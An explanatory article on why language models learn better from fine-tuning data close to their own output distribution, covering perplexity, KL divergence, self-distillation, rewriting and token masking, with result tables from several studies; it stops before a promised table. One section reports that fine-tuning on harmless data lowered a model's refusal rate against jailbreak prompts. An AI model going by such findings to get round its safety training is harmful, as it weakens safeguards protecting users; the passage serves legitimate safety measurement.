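# Why language models learn faster from fine-tuning data in their own output distribution

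## What it means for text to lie in a model's own distribution

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model that has already learned from a very large body of text. Developers use it to make the model better at a particular task, such as school mathematics or programming, and usually train it on questions with answers. Several groups of researchers have found that a model often ends up better at the task, and keeps more of its other abilities, when the answers come from a language model, even the one being trained, than when they come from people. The usual explanation is that such answers lie in or close to the model's own distribution, meaning the probabilities it gives to possible answers before fine-tuning begins. How good this explanation is depends a lot on what "close" and "faster" mean, and both can be defined exactly.

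### From next-token probabilities to fine-tuning

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits or symbols. For any stretch of text, the network computes a score (a logit) for every token that could come next, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_w = \frac{e^{u_w}}{\sum_v e^{u_v}}$$

A language model gives each token in its vocabulary a score, and the scores are converted to probabilities. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give an example of predicting the next token after "So long and thanks for" from a vocabulary of only four words. Scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. To generate text, software draws one token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of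 a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from everything before it. The model therefore gives a probability to every possible answer to a question, and these probabilities are its distribution.

The software usually sharpens the probabilities before drawing by dividing the scores by a "temperature" below 1. At a temperature of 0.5, "all" rises to 0.59 and "that" falls to 0.02. A model's typical output is therefore even more predictable than its raw probabilities suggest.

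Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) takes a question and a given answer and raises the probability of that answer. The loss for each token is the negative logarithm of its probability, −ln p, and training adjusts the network's weights to lower the average loss. Lambert (2026) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this is the same loss as in the original training, except that developers mask the question so only the answer's tokens count. Lowering the loss pushes up the score of the correct token with a force of 1 − p and pushes down the score of each other token with a force equal to that token's probability. The upward push is therefore stronger when the correct token is less probable. If the training text continues with "that", which has probability 0.08, the upward force is 0.92, compared with 0.56 if it continues with "all", which has probability 0.44.

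During fine-tuning, the model predicts each token from the preceding text of the training answer, even where it would have written something else. When a human wrote the answer, the model is therefore trained to continue partial solutions, some of which it would rarely have reached on its own.

### Perplexity

Researchers measure how predictable a text is for a model by its perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. For an answer y of N tokens to a question x:

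$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(y_i \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 1 means the model gave every token a probability of 1. If it gave every token a probability of one in five, the perplexity would be 5.

If the four tokens of an answer have probabilities 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.6, their negative logarithms are 0.69, 0.22, 0.11 and 0.51. The mean is 0.38, and the perplexity is about 1.47. If the third probability were 0.01 instead of 0.9, that token's negative logarithm would be 4.61, the mean would rise to 1.51, and the perplexity would be about 4.52. That one improbable token would supply three quarters of the total negative logarithm. It would be harder to spot in a longer answer. Among a hundred tokens that otherwise average 0.38, it would raise the perplexity only from 1.47 to 1.53. This is why some researchers look at individual tokens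 instead of averages.

Perplexity depends on how a model splits text into tokens, so Jurafsky and Martin advise comparing perplexities only between models that split text the same way. It also doesn't measure whether an answer is correct. *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as mainly reflecting fluency and fit with the model's style. In its demonstration, a model asked to restate correct answers as repetitively as possible produced text with lower perplexity than GPT-4's ordinary answers.

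### One problem, two solutions

*Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) compares two solutions to a competition problem that asks for the sum of the reciprocals of the roots of 5x² + 3x + 4. The human solution calls the roots a and b, adds 1/a and 1/b to get (a + b)/ab, uses a + b = −3/5 and ab = 4/5, and goes straight to −3/4. The solution by Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta, calls the roots r₁ and r₂, cites Vieta's formulas (the rule that gives the sum and product of roots), states both values, and writes out −3/5 over 4/5 before giving −3/4.

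The two solutions use the same mathematics, but when Wu and colleagues coloured every token to which Llama gave a probability of 0.4 or less, the human solution had more coloured tokens. Much of the difference probably comes from points where several continuations would do equally well, such as which letters to use, what to state first, and whether to name the theorem. The human writer follows personal habits at those points, while the model, because of how it generates text, mostly picks continuations to which it already gave a high probability. The human solution also skips the compound fraction and goes straight to the final number. Numbers seem to matter. Across the MATH dataset of competition problems, Wu and colleagues found that improbable number tokens were far rarer in the models' own answers than in the human ones.

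### Whose answers are predictable

Wu and colleagues also measured average perplexity, again with Llama 3 8B Instruct, on MATH and on MBPP, a set of short Python programming tasks.

| Source of the answers | MBPP | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Self-output: sampled from the model, kept if correct | 1.16 | 1.34 |
| Self-rewritten: human answer, rephrased by the model | 1.69 | 2.11 |
| Human-written | 4.83 | 2.45 |

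The self-output figures are partly a result of selection, because the researchers drew up to 32 answers per problem at a temperature of 0.7, discarded the wrong ones, and kept the remaining answer with the lowest perplexity. On MATH, the perplexity of the rewritten answers varied more than that of the human answers, which Wu and colleagues attribute to errors the model introduced while rephrasing.

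A model usually gives other models' answers a perplexity between that of its own answers and that of human ones. Ren, Wu and Liu (2024), in *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, found that Mistral-7B-Instruct-v2 and Llama2-13B-chat both gave lower perplexity to answers from GPT-4, Claude 3.5 and each other than to human answers. They suspect that overlapping training data is part of the cause. Each model also gave lower perplexity to its own answers than to the other's, after GPT-4 had corrected the mistakes in both sets with as few changes as possible. Mistral's average perplexity was 2.47 on its own corrected answers, 3.51 on Llama's corrected answers and 3.81 on GPT-4's answers. Llama's was 2.75 on its own corrected answers and 3.32 on Mistral's.

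A model's own output is typically the most predictable to it, followed by answers it has rewritten, other models' answers, and human answers. The two middle places are less certain than the ends because they come from different experiments with different models. The order also describes averages, so knowing who wrote a text is only a rough guide to its perplexity. Ren and colleagues had GPT-4 answer grade-school maths questions and paraphrase its own answers, then sorted the versions by perplexity. Mistral's perplexity was 2.20 for the low group and 5.58 for the high group, although GPT-4 wrote both.

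### Distance between distributions

Perplexity scores a text. To compare two whole distributions, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two are equal and grows as they part:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_y P(y)\,\ln\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

The order of P and Q matters because the divergence averages over what P produces. Suppose a question can be answered in two styles, and human writers use each half the time, while the model gives one a probability of 0.99 and the other 0.01. The divergence is 1.61 when the human distribution comes first, because half of the human answers are in a style the model almost never uses. It is only 0.64 when the model's distribution comes first, because humans often use the style the model prefers.

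If P is the target distribution and Q is the model being trained, KL(P‖Q) is called forward KL and KL(Q‖P) is called reverse KL. Lambert shows that SFT minimises forward KL. The average loss on answers drawn from P equals KL(P‖Q) plus the entropy of P, which measures how varied those answers are and which training cannot change. This equation gives a precise meaning to text lying in the model's own distribution. If the answers are plain samples from the model itself, the KL term is zero and the loss is just the entropy of the model's own distribution, whereas the loss on human answers includes both terms.

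### Forgetting, and where the data come from

Forgetting is the loss of abilities that a model had before fine-tuning. According to *Patch the Distribution Mismatch* (2026), fine-tuning erodes general abilities most when the new data lie far from what the model trained on earlier. Wu and colleagues measure forgetting by averaging the relative changes in a model's scores on tasks that it did not train on. After SFT on human-written solutions to 374 short programming tasks from MBPP, Llama 3 8B Instruct's accuracy on grade-school word problems fell from 72.6% to 18.5%. Its scores on competition maths, science questions and database queries fell by between a seventh and a quarter, and the average loss was about 35%.

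Researchers also use KL divergence to measure how far a fine-tuned model has drifted from its starting point. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) reports evidence that the amount of forgetting depends on this drift.

The terms for where training text comes from are borrowed from reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). On-policy data are samples from the model as it currently stands, and off-policy data come from anywhere else. Lambert points out that people who work on language models often also use "on-policy" for text from the version of the model that existed just before training. The strict sense is more useful because it separates being on-policy from lying in the model's own distribution. Answers that a model produced once, before fine-tuning, lie in its own distribution, but they are off-policy from the first weight update onwards. *Continual Learning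 in Transition* accordingly classifies training on self-rewritten answers as off-policy.

Off-policy data can also be good training data. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) argues that SFT can be very efficient when the partial answers in the dataset resemble useful ones the model would reach itself, because every token then carries a learning signal and no sampling is needed. It attributes SFT's problems to datasets that lack this resemblance. The data source is also a separate choice from the direction of KL. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) varied the two independently and found no consistent advantage for on-policy data in final accuracy or forgetting, though on-policy data did help models with harder variants of one arithmetic task.

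### Three meanings of "faster"

The claim that a model learns faster from text like its own may mean that it reaches a given accuracy in fewer training steps, that it ends up more accurate after training on the same questions, or that it forgets less while learning the new skill.

Showing that a model learns in fewer steps requires plotting its accuracy on unseen questions during training. Wu and colleagues did this for the MBPP programming benchmark and found that the accuracy of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, levelled off earlier when it was trained on self-output than on human answers. But producing self-output also takes computing time. With Llama 3 8B Instruct, generating and filtering it took 16.8 GPU hours, while the fine-tuning itself took at most two.

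Ren and colleagues measured higher final accuracy. After training on 1,000 algebra problems, Mistral solved 20.6% of the test problems when the training answers came from humans and 30.2% when they came from GPT-4. This result doesn't show whether Mistral learned in fewer steps. Comparisons that use a model's own answers also may not cover the same questions, because questions the model can't solve drop out. Llama, for example, produced usable answers to only 213 of the 374 MBPP tasks.

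A model can forget less without becoming more accurate on the task it is trained on. When Wu and colleagues trained Llama on self-rewritten answers to the MBPP programming task, its average performance drop on other tasks shrank from about 35% to about 5%. But its score on MBPP itself fell 9.6% below the starting point, compared with 2.2% after training on human answers.

A low training loss is different from all three. The loss is the logarithm of the perplexity, so predictable text has a low loss before any training happens. Going by the MBPP averages, Llama would start at a loss of roughly 0.15 on its own answers and 1.6 on the human ones. Wu and colleagues show much lower loss curves for self-output and link them to convergence in fewer passes through the data, but most of that gap could exist before training starts. If every token in a text already has a probability of 1, the loss is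 zero and training on the text changes nothing.

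## Human-written against model-written answers

Two studies from 2024 found that models learned less from human answers than from their own, even though human answers surprise a model more. Both used small open models that have long been superseded, so their absolute scores are now mostly of historical interest. Their controls are more useful because they partly separate the effect of an answer's predictability from the effects of its length, its correctness and the question it answers.

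### A thousand questions, different answers

Ren and colleagues kept the training questions fixed and changed who wrote the answers. They took 1,000 grade-school word problems from GSM8K and 1,000 algebra problems from MATH. They also took 1,000 multiple-choice questions about everyday common sense from ECQA, which includes human-written explanations. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct-v2 and Llama2-13B-chat separately on the human answers, on answers from GPT-4 and on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For the math problems, the prompts to GPT-4 and Claude contained only the question. For ECQA, they also included the correct option, but not the human explanation.

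| Model and task (% correct) | Untrained | Human answers | GPT-4 answers | Claude answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, GSM8K | 41.3 | 43.4 | 59.7 | 58.6 |
| Mistral, algebra | 18.5 | 20.6 | 30.2 | 27.7 |
| Mistral, ECQA | 50.4 | 68.0 | 72.2 | 71.4 |
| Llama 2, GSM8K | 35.0 | 36.4 | 42.8 | 43.3 |
| Llama 2, algebra | 12.5 | 12.6 | 15.0 | 13.7 |
| Llama 2, ECQA | 59.7 | 63.1 | 65.6 | 67.8 |

On GSM8K, fine-tuning on a thousand human solutions raised Mistral's score by two points, while a thousand GPT-4 solutions raised it by eighteen. The difference was much smaller on ECQA, because human explanations raised Mistral's score by almost eighteen points. Human answers can therefore improve a small model a good deal, although they helped very little with math in this experiment.

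Human-written answers also did more harm to other skills. Training on human algebra solutions cut Mistral's GSM8K score from 41.3% to 26.4%, while training on GPT-4's solutions to the same problems raised it to 55.3%. For Llama 2, training on human ECQA explanations cut the GSM8K score from 35.0% to 13.2%, while GPT-4's explanations raised it to 37.9%.

Most of the exceptions also come from Llama 2. On the MBPP programming tasks, it scored 20.0% after training on human answers, 20.2% after GPT-4's and 20.4% after Claude's, which are nearly the same. After training on algebra, it did better on GSM8K if the algebra solutions came from people (36.0%) than if they came from GPT-4 (35.0%) or Claude (31.7%). After training on GSM8K, its algebra score was also highest with human answers. Some of these gaps amount to about ten test problems, so they may be noise, but the large and regular advantage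 in the table appears mainly with Mistral.

### Length, wording and authorship

GPT-4's answers are longer than human ones, and a common explanation at the time was that models learned more from them because of the extra intermediate steps. Ren and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4 write even longer answers. The human algebra solutions averaged 163 tokens, and GPT-4's ordinary ones averaged 329. Mistral reached 30.2% accuracy after training on GPT-4's ordinary solutions. Its accuracy fell to 23.9% with solutions that GPT-4 was prompted to write step by step, which averaged 452 tokens. It fell to 22.3% with human solutions that GPT-4 had expanded with extra detail while keeping their wording, which averaged 484 tokens. More detail is therefore not better in itself. The results don't rule out that human solutions skip steps a small model needs, because GPT-4's ordinary solutions were still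 twice as long as the human ones.

Paraphrases give a more direct test of predictability. Ren and colleagues trained Mistral on answers that GPT-4 had paraphrased, putting the more predictable version of each answer in one training set and the less predictable version in another. The two sets should contain the same reasoning, but Mistral scored 60.0% on GSM8K with the more predictable set and 54.7% with the other. On algebra, it scored 30.3% with the more predictable set and 23.1% with the other. They repeated the test with Claude as the writer and with Llama 2 as the model in training. The more predictable set led to higher scores in all twelve comparisons, though once by only a tenth of a point.

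Predictability can explain only part of the advantage of GPT-4's answers over human ones. On GSM8K, the model trained on GPT-4's answers scored about sixteen points higher than the one trained on human answers. Rewording GPT-4's answers to be less predictable reduced that lead by only about five points, to eleven, even though the reworded answers had a higher average perplexity for Mistral than the human answers (5.58 compared with 4.54). The remaining lead must come from something else about GPT-4's answers, perhaps clearer intermediate steps.

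All of these answers came from models much stronger than Mistral, so Ren and colleagues also ran a version in which Mistral wrote the answers itself. They showed it two of its own correct answers and asked it to rewrite the human answers in the same style. They kept a rewritten answer only if its final result was right, which left 73.7% of the GSM8K questions, 91.2% of ECQA and 24% of algebra. Training on the rewritten answers brought Mistral to 51.0% on GSM8K, against 43.4% for the human originals, and to 69.0% on ECQA, against 68.0%. On algebra it scored a point lower than with the human answers, after training on about a quarter as many questions. Llama 2 could not follow the rewriting examples, so they did not train it this way.

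Ren and colleagues sampled up to five unaided answers per question from Mistral and kept a correct one where there was one. On ECQA, training on these gave 58.6%, almost ten points below training on the human explanations. When they read the answers, they found that many had reached the right option without sound reasoning. This is plausible for a multiple-choice test, because someone guessing among five options has about a two-in-three chance of being right at least once in five tries, and a filter that checks only the chosen option will keep the bad explanation that came with a lucky guess.

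The last experiment used answers in which GPT-4 had corrected the small models' mistakes with as few changes as possible. In one example, the small model calculated how many pages a man writes in a year if he sends a three-page letter to each of two friends twice a week. It did not double the number of letters and got 312. GPT-4 added the missing step, got 624, and kept the original's cheerful opening line.

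Training on such repaired answers worked about as well as training on complete answers by GPT-4. Mistral scored 56.2% on GSM8K after training on its own repaired answers and 59.7% after training on GPT-4's. The corresponding scores were 31.4% and 30.2% on algebra, and 40.9% and 36.5% on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python tasks. The MBPP result is the most useful one for the question of length, because Mistral scored higher after training on the repaired programs (35.4%) than on the human ones (27.6%), even though the repaired programs were shorter, averaging 64 tokens against 72. GPT-4 did not always manage the repair, so some of the repaired answers were still wrong.

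### Rewriting the training set before fine-tuning

The other 2024 study, *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Yang, Pang and colleagues, 2024), focused more on forgetting. It proposed self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), in which the model rewrites the whole training set before training on it. Calling this method "rewriting SDFT" avoids confusion with a 2026 method with the same abbreviation, in which a copy of the model that sees the answer teaches a copy that does not.

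For each training example, the model receives the question and the original answer, along with the instruction "Using the reference answer as a guide, write your own response." For mathematics the prompt differs slightly and ends with an invitation to think step by step. Software then checks the rewritten answer with a simple rule. In mathematics it extracts the final result and compares it with the original one. If they match, the rewritten answer ỹ replaces the original answer y, and if they don't, the original stays:

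$$\tilde{y}' = \begin{cases} \tilde{y} & \text{if the final result matches that of } y \\ y & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Ordinary fine-tuning follows, on the loss

$$L(\theta) = -\ln f_\theta(\tilde{y}' \mid c, x)$$

where c is the task description, x the question and f the probability that the model with weights θ gives to the answer. The reference answer does not appear after the bar. The model wrote ỹ while looking at the reference, but in training it has to produce ỹ from the question alone.

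The rewriting often changes little of substance. One training example asks for a call to a function in Amazon's cloud software. The original answer is only the call, and the rewritten answer adds a paragraph explaining it. In another, a short sentence naming three kinds of machine learning becomes a numbered list with definitions. The rewritten answer to a word problem about car washing keeps the arithmetic and adds an introductory phrase.

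Yang and colleagues tested the method mostly on Llama-2-7b-chat. Ordinary fine-tuning on OpenFunctions, a dataset of function calls, raised the model's OpenFunctions score from 19.6% to 34.8%, but lowered its GSM8K score from 29.4% to 21.5% and its HumanEval score from 13.4% to 9.8%. With rewritten answers, OpenFunctions rose to 36.6%, GSM8K stayed at 29.1% and HumanEval rose to 15.2%. HumanEval has only 164 tasks, so its changes reflect small differences in the number solved, from 22 before training to 16 after ordinary fine-tuning and 25 after fine-tuning on rewritten answers. The GSM8K result is more reliable because that test is much larger.

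The benefit of rewriting depended on the dataset. With MagiCoder, a collection of programming exercises, rewriting reduced forgetting, but most of it remained. The OpenFunctions score fell from 19.6% to 3.6% after training on the original answers and to 8.0% after training on the rewritten ones. The original answers gave a slightly better HumanEval score (18.9% against 18.3%).

When Yang and colleagues mixed original and rewritten answers in different proportions, a larger share of rewritten answers went with smaller changes to the weights, outputs more like the starting model's, and better scores on other tasks. This graded trend is better evidence than a single comparison. Scores on tests of general knowledge barely changed under either kind of training, and for the model trained on OpenFunctions they differed from the starting model's by less than a point. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore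 probably damaged the model's habit of answering other kinds of questions usefully more than its stored facts.

### Safety scores after training on arithmetic

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken this. Yang and colleagues measured this effect with AdvBench, a list of requests for harmful content. They presented the requests both alone and with a jailbreak, a fixed string of characters that earlier researchers had designed to make models comply. They also used AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 judges whether a model's answer to a general request is better than an older OpenAI model's.

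| Llama-2-7b-chat | Safe rate, plain requests | Safe rate, with jailbreak | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 99.81 | 88.85 | 66.04 |
| GSM8K, original answers | 82.12 | 54.81 | 23.38 |
| GSM8K, rewritten answers | 87.12 | 65.58 | 66.73 |
| OpenFunctions, original answers | 98.27 | 87.31 | 35.49 |
| OpenFunctions, rewritten answers | 99.23 | 94.42 | 67.66 |

Fine-tuning on grade-school arithmetic lowered the model's jailbreak safe rate by 34 points, and training on rewritten solutions instead recovered 11 of those points. The recovery was larger for Dolly, a collection of general instructions, where the safe rate was 26.5% after training on the original answers and 72.7% after training on the rewritten ones.

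These safety scores come from matching set phrases, typically those used in refusals. A model that has learned to reply to everything with two terse lines of calculation will produce no such phrase, and can count as unsafe even if its reply is harmless. A reply that opens with an apology and then complies may count as safe. Rewritten answers preserve the model's usual phrasing, so this scoring probably favours models trained on them. The AlpacaEval numbers raise a similar worry, because a judge may prefer fuller answers, and the original GSM8K and OpenFunctions answers are very short. I would be surprised if the whole effect were an artefact, but I wouldn't take "34 points less safe" literally. Yang and colleagues note that they tried only one set of requests and fixed jailbreak strings.

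### Newer models

Mistral 7B and Llama 2 were weak at mathematics, and a stronger model might learn equally well from human-written and model-written answers. The replications from 2025 and 2026 mostly used open models released in 2024, which are much weaker than the best models of late 2026 but strong enough for the effect to start changing.

*Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, from the same team as the Mistral experiments, repeats the comparison, this time with answers from GPT-4o and results averaged over three training runs.

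| Training answers (% correct on the same task) | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, human | 44.2 | 67.8 | 89.9 |
| GSM8K, GPT-4o | 62.0 | 81.6 | 89.7 |
| Algebra, human | 19.4 | 40.4 | 89.4 |
| Algebra, GPT-4o | 32.4 | 55.9 | 91.6 |
| MBPP, human | 32.5 | 44.5 | 59.0 |
| MBPP, GPT-4o | 36.2 | 48.2 | 59.1 |

Llama 3 still showed a gap on GSM8K, but it may have a different cause. Llama 3 scored 79.4% after training on 100 human-written solutions and 68.1% after training on 1,000. With GPT-4o's solutions, its score rose from 79.1% to 81.4% over the same range. Yang and colleagues, who used a somewhat different test procedure, measured the untrained model at 81.6%. The gap therefore seems to come from the human answers making Llama 3 worse, especially in larger numbers, while GPT-4o's answers added almost nothing to its arithmetic. For Qwen2.5, which could already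 solve nine problems in ten, it made no difference on GSM8K whether humans or a model wrote the answers.

Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, found the same loss of effect in a smaller Qwen2.5 model, but only on some tasks. They trained models that had not yet been instruction-tuned on solutions by Gemma 2 27B, a larger Google model. Qwen2.5 1.5B gained little on GSM8K or MATH, where it was already good. On MBPP, it reached 28% when trained on human programs and 47% when trained on Gemma's. The effect therefore seems to depend more on how much the model still has to learn about a task than on the model's age.

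Chandra and colleagues drew 64 solutions per problem from Gemma and separated those with right final answers from those with wrong ones. On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B scored 39% after training on human solutions, 58% after training on Gemma's solutions with right answers and, more surprisingly, 59% after training on those with wrong answers. Solutions with wrong answers often contain mostly good reasoning, and those with right answers sometimes contain bad reasoning. Of ten right-answer solutions that the researchers read closely, four were fundamentally flawed.

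Answers that are wrong throughout make poor training data even when the model finds them predictable. Chandra and colleagues also asked Gemma for solutions with invented formulas and false lemmas. Training on these began at about the same loss as training on good Gemma solutions (0.59 against 0.57, with 0.86 for human ones), so by that measure both sets were about equally close to the small model's distribution. Yet Gemma 2 2B scored only 8% on MATH after training on the wrong solutions, compared with 17% after human solutions and 23% after good Gemma ones. All three models also learned much more from correct solutions than from wrong ones on the harder arithmetic puzzle Countdown.

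They then had Gemma paraphrase the human MATH solutions, which raised Gemma 2 2B from 17% to 20% and Gemma 2 9B from 30% to 37%. They attribute the gain to the paraphrases being closer to the model's own distribution, but average perplexity fell only from 4.00 to 3.87. A three per cent drop seems too small to explain a seven-point gain, so either perplexity fell much more on a few important tokens or the paraphrasing improved the solutions in some other way.

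Results for rewriting by the target model itself are more mixed. *Mind the Gap* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested it on about 48,000 mathematics problems. If any of the model's ten attempts solved a problem, the researchers kept one of the correct attempts. Otherwise the model read the dataset's solution and tried again in its own words, and if that failed too, they kept the dataset's solution. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct averaged 15.4% on five mathematics tests before training, 11.4% after ordinary fine-tuning and 19.1% after training on the rewritten set. A Qwen2.5 model specialised in mathematics went from 21.7% to 23.2% with the original solutions and to 30.3% with the rewritten ones. For the Qwen model, keeping the original solutions and giving less weight to improbable tokens worked better than rewriting alone, at 36.6%, and combining the two methods reached 42.0%.

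*Patch the Distribution Mismatch* reports an independent rerun of rewriting SDFT, again on mathematics, with less favorable results. For Llama 3.2 3B, the average over general benchmarks fell from 45.2 to 37.3 after ordinary fine-tuning and to 40.3 after rewriting SDFT, so rewriting reduced forgetting. But it also reduced the gain in mathematics, where the average rose from 18.9 to 21.8 with the original solutions and only to 19.8 with the rewritten ones. A smaller Llama and Mistral 7B v0.3 showed the same trade-off. The mathematics gain from ordinary fine-tuning conflicts with Zhao and colleagues' finding that it made Llama 3.1 worse at mathematics. The two experiments used different models and partly different training problems, and neither shows which difference explains the conflict.

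*Patch the Distribution Mismatch* offers a plausible reason why rewriting underperforms. The model writes ỹ with the reference answer and a rewriting instruction in view, so ỹ may not be probable given the question alone, which is all the model sees in training. The team therefore used reinforcement learning to train a rewriter, rewarding versions to which the original model assigned high probability given only the question. A rewrite earned this reward only if it had the right answer and valid reasoning, and it earned a further reward for differing from the other rewrites. With Llama 3.2 3B, the resulting data gave a mathematics average of 21.1 and a general average of 43.2, which recovers most of what each of the other methods lost.

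### Easier questions

Questions that a model can't solve drop out of its self-output, so a comparison with the full human dataset varies the difficulty of the questions as well as who wrote the answers. This selection is strong in Zhao and colleagues' results for Llama 3.1, where the dataset's own solutions had an average log-probability of −193 on problems the model solved unaided, −342 on problems it solved after reading the solution, and −388 on problems it still couldn't solve. These are evidently totals over whole solutions, so part of the difference comes from harder problems having longer solutions.

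Ren and colleagues checked for this only on algebra. Mistral had produced acceptable rewritten answers to 240 algebra problems, so they also trained it on the human answers to the same 240. It scored 19.6% with the rewritten answers and 17.4% with the human ones. That difference favors the rewritten answers, but it is about 17 of 752 test problems, and the model scored 18.5% before fine-tuning. They ran no matching control on GSM8K, where the rewritten answers led to a score more than seven points higher, although the human set there was larger, which gave it some advantage.

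Designs with a fallback avoid this problem by keeping every question and changing only the answers. Ren and colleagues built one such set by replacing human answers with Mistral's wherever Mistral had answered correctly. Training on it gave 49.1% on GSM8K, against 43.4% for human answers alone, and 22.7% against 20.6% on algebra. On ECQA it did much worse than training on the human answers, again probably because of lucky guesses. The rewriting form of SDFT and the method of Zhao and colleagues also keep every question.

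The MBPP experiment by Chandra and colleagues is even stricter. Their human programs and Gemma's faulty programs answered the same 354 problems, and Gemma had failed each one at least once, so the set did not favour easy problems. Models trained on the faulty programs still did better than models trained on the human ones, by 4 points for Gemma 2 2B, 3 for Llama 3.1 8B and 17 for Qwen2.5 1.5B. Easier questions can't explain this result, though they may have inflated some of the 2024 numbers.

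### Familiar text by other authors

Ren and colleagues describe a predictable answer as "familiar" to the model, but their results don't support equating "familiar" with "written by the model itself". Mistral scored 59.7% on GSM8K when fine-tuned on GPT-4's answers and 51.0% when fine-tuned on human answers that it had rewritten. Its own unaided correct answers (44.9%) were hardly better training data than human ones (43.4%).

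The repaired answers allow a cleaner comparison because GPT-4 corrected both Mistral's and Llama 2's. Mistral's own repaired answers were more predictable to it, but it did better after training on them only on GSM8K and algebra. It did better with Llama 2's on ECQA, MBPP and HumanEval. Llama 2 did better with its own on four of the five tasks, mostly by small margins. These experiments are too small to establish whether a model benefits more from answers it wrote itself.

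Much of the benefit thus seems to come from features that language models share, such as how they order steps, name quantities and introduce a result. A stronger model's answers also add content that the smaller model could not have produced. Most comparisons with GPT-4 combine these two advantages, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes. A developer then has to choose which of several model-written versions to use.

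### Choosing a data source by familiarity

Ren, Chen and Liu (2025), in *Efficiently Selecting Response Generation Strategies for Synthetic Data Construction by Self-Aligned Perplexity*, turned the idea of familiarity into a selection rule. They wanted a measure that repetitive text would not fool as easily as it fools perplexity. In principle, they argue, the familiarity of an answer ŷ should be its average similarity s to the answers y that the model M might give:

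$$F(\hat{y}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim M}\left[s(y, \hat{y})\right]$$

If s counts only exact matches, this reduces to the probability of ŷ, which is what perplexity measures. A looser similarity measure would also count answers the model would have phrased a little differently.

Nobody can compute that average over all possible answers, so they use a substitute called self-aligned perplexity. The model first answers a few questions itself. To score a candidate answer to one question, the software places the model's own answer to a different question in the prompt, with an instruction to follow its style, and then computes the ordinary perplexity of the candidate. Using another question's answer keeps the model from simply copying the solution. The score of a data source is the average over K questions:

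$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \text{perplexity}\big(\hat{y}_i \mid x_i,\, M(x_{i+1})\big)$$

where the last question borrows the model's answer to the first. The developer picks the source with the lowest score and uses it to write the full training set.

The preprint *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* shows that a style example in the prompt can change which answers have lower perplexity. When the example was one of GPT-4o's normal answers, repetitive answers no longer had lower perplexity than normal ones. For Mistral on ECQA, the perplexity of repetitive answers rose from 4.94 to 5.62, while that of GPT-4o's normal answers fell from 5.55 to 4.77. Self-aligned perplexity, which is measured with a style example, can also help identify the better training set. For Mistral on GSM8K, ordinary perplexity was lower for Claude's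 direct answers, but self-aligned perplexity was lower for step-by-step answers, which trained the better model (62.7% against 59.2%).

The full comparison covered 16 datasets, three target models and several combinations of prompt and source model. With 50 sample answers per source, training sets chosen by the rule gave an average accuracy of 64.19%, compared with 62.97% averaged over all sources. Always using the best single source, Claude's direct answers, gave an accuracy 0.66 points below the rule's. The rule's advantage over the average source grew to 3.5 points on tasks where more training data helped most. On tasks where extra data helped at least a little, the rule did slightly better than training a trial model on 100 examples from each source and keeping the winner, which takes far more compute.

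The rank correlation between the scores and the actual results on those tasks was about 0.42, which is useful for choosing among sources but leaves most of the differences between them unexplained. The candidates were all language models, so the gain of about a point reflects how much familiarity helps among model-written answers, which differ much less from one another than Mistral's human and GPT-4 training sets do.

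## Surprising tokens as a cause of the damage

A familiarity score is used to choose between whole answers, which can differ in wording, order of steps and reasoning as well as in predictability. Wu and colleagues asked whether a model benefits from having written an answer itself, or only from the answer containing few tokens that it finds improbable. They left the text of the human answers unchanged but excluded the improbable tokens from the training signal. This removed a large difference in predictability, since Llama 3 8B's mean perplexity on MBPP was about four times as high for the human programs as for its own.

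### Selective token masking

Before fine-tuning, the untrained model reads each human answer once and gives every token a probability. The perplexity of a single token is one divided by that probability. Training then runs as usual, except that tokens with a perplexity above a threshold τ do not count in the loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t m_t \ln p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}), \qquad m_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } 1/p_{\theta_0}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \le \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

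Here θ₀ is the starting weights. The masked tokens stay in the text, so the model still reads them when it predicts what follows, but training no longer teaches it to produce them. Wu and colleagues mostly set τ to 2.5, which masks every token with a probability below 0.4, about a fifth to a quarter of the total. In an answer whose four tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.8, 0.01 and 0.6, only the third is masked. Llama took 4.5 minutes on a GPU to score the 374 MBPP answers, compared with almost 17 hours for self-output.

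They measured the results in two ways. Task improvement is the relative change in accuracy *a* on the task the model trained on. Backward transfer is the average of the same relative change over the *n* tasks it did not train on:

$$\text{TI} = \frac{a^{\text{after}} - a^{\text{before}}}{a^{\text{before}}}, \qquad \text{BWT} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{a_i^{\text{after}} - a_i^{\text{before}}}{a_i^{\text{before}}}$$

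Negative backward transfer means forgetting. Both measures are relative to the starting score, so a drop of nine points is −63% on the database-query test BIRD, where Gemma 2 2B started at 13.9%. Each cell below gives backward transfer, then task improvement, in per cent.

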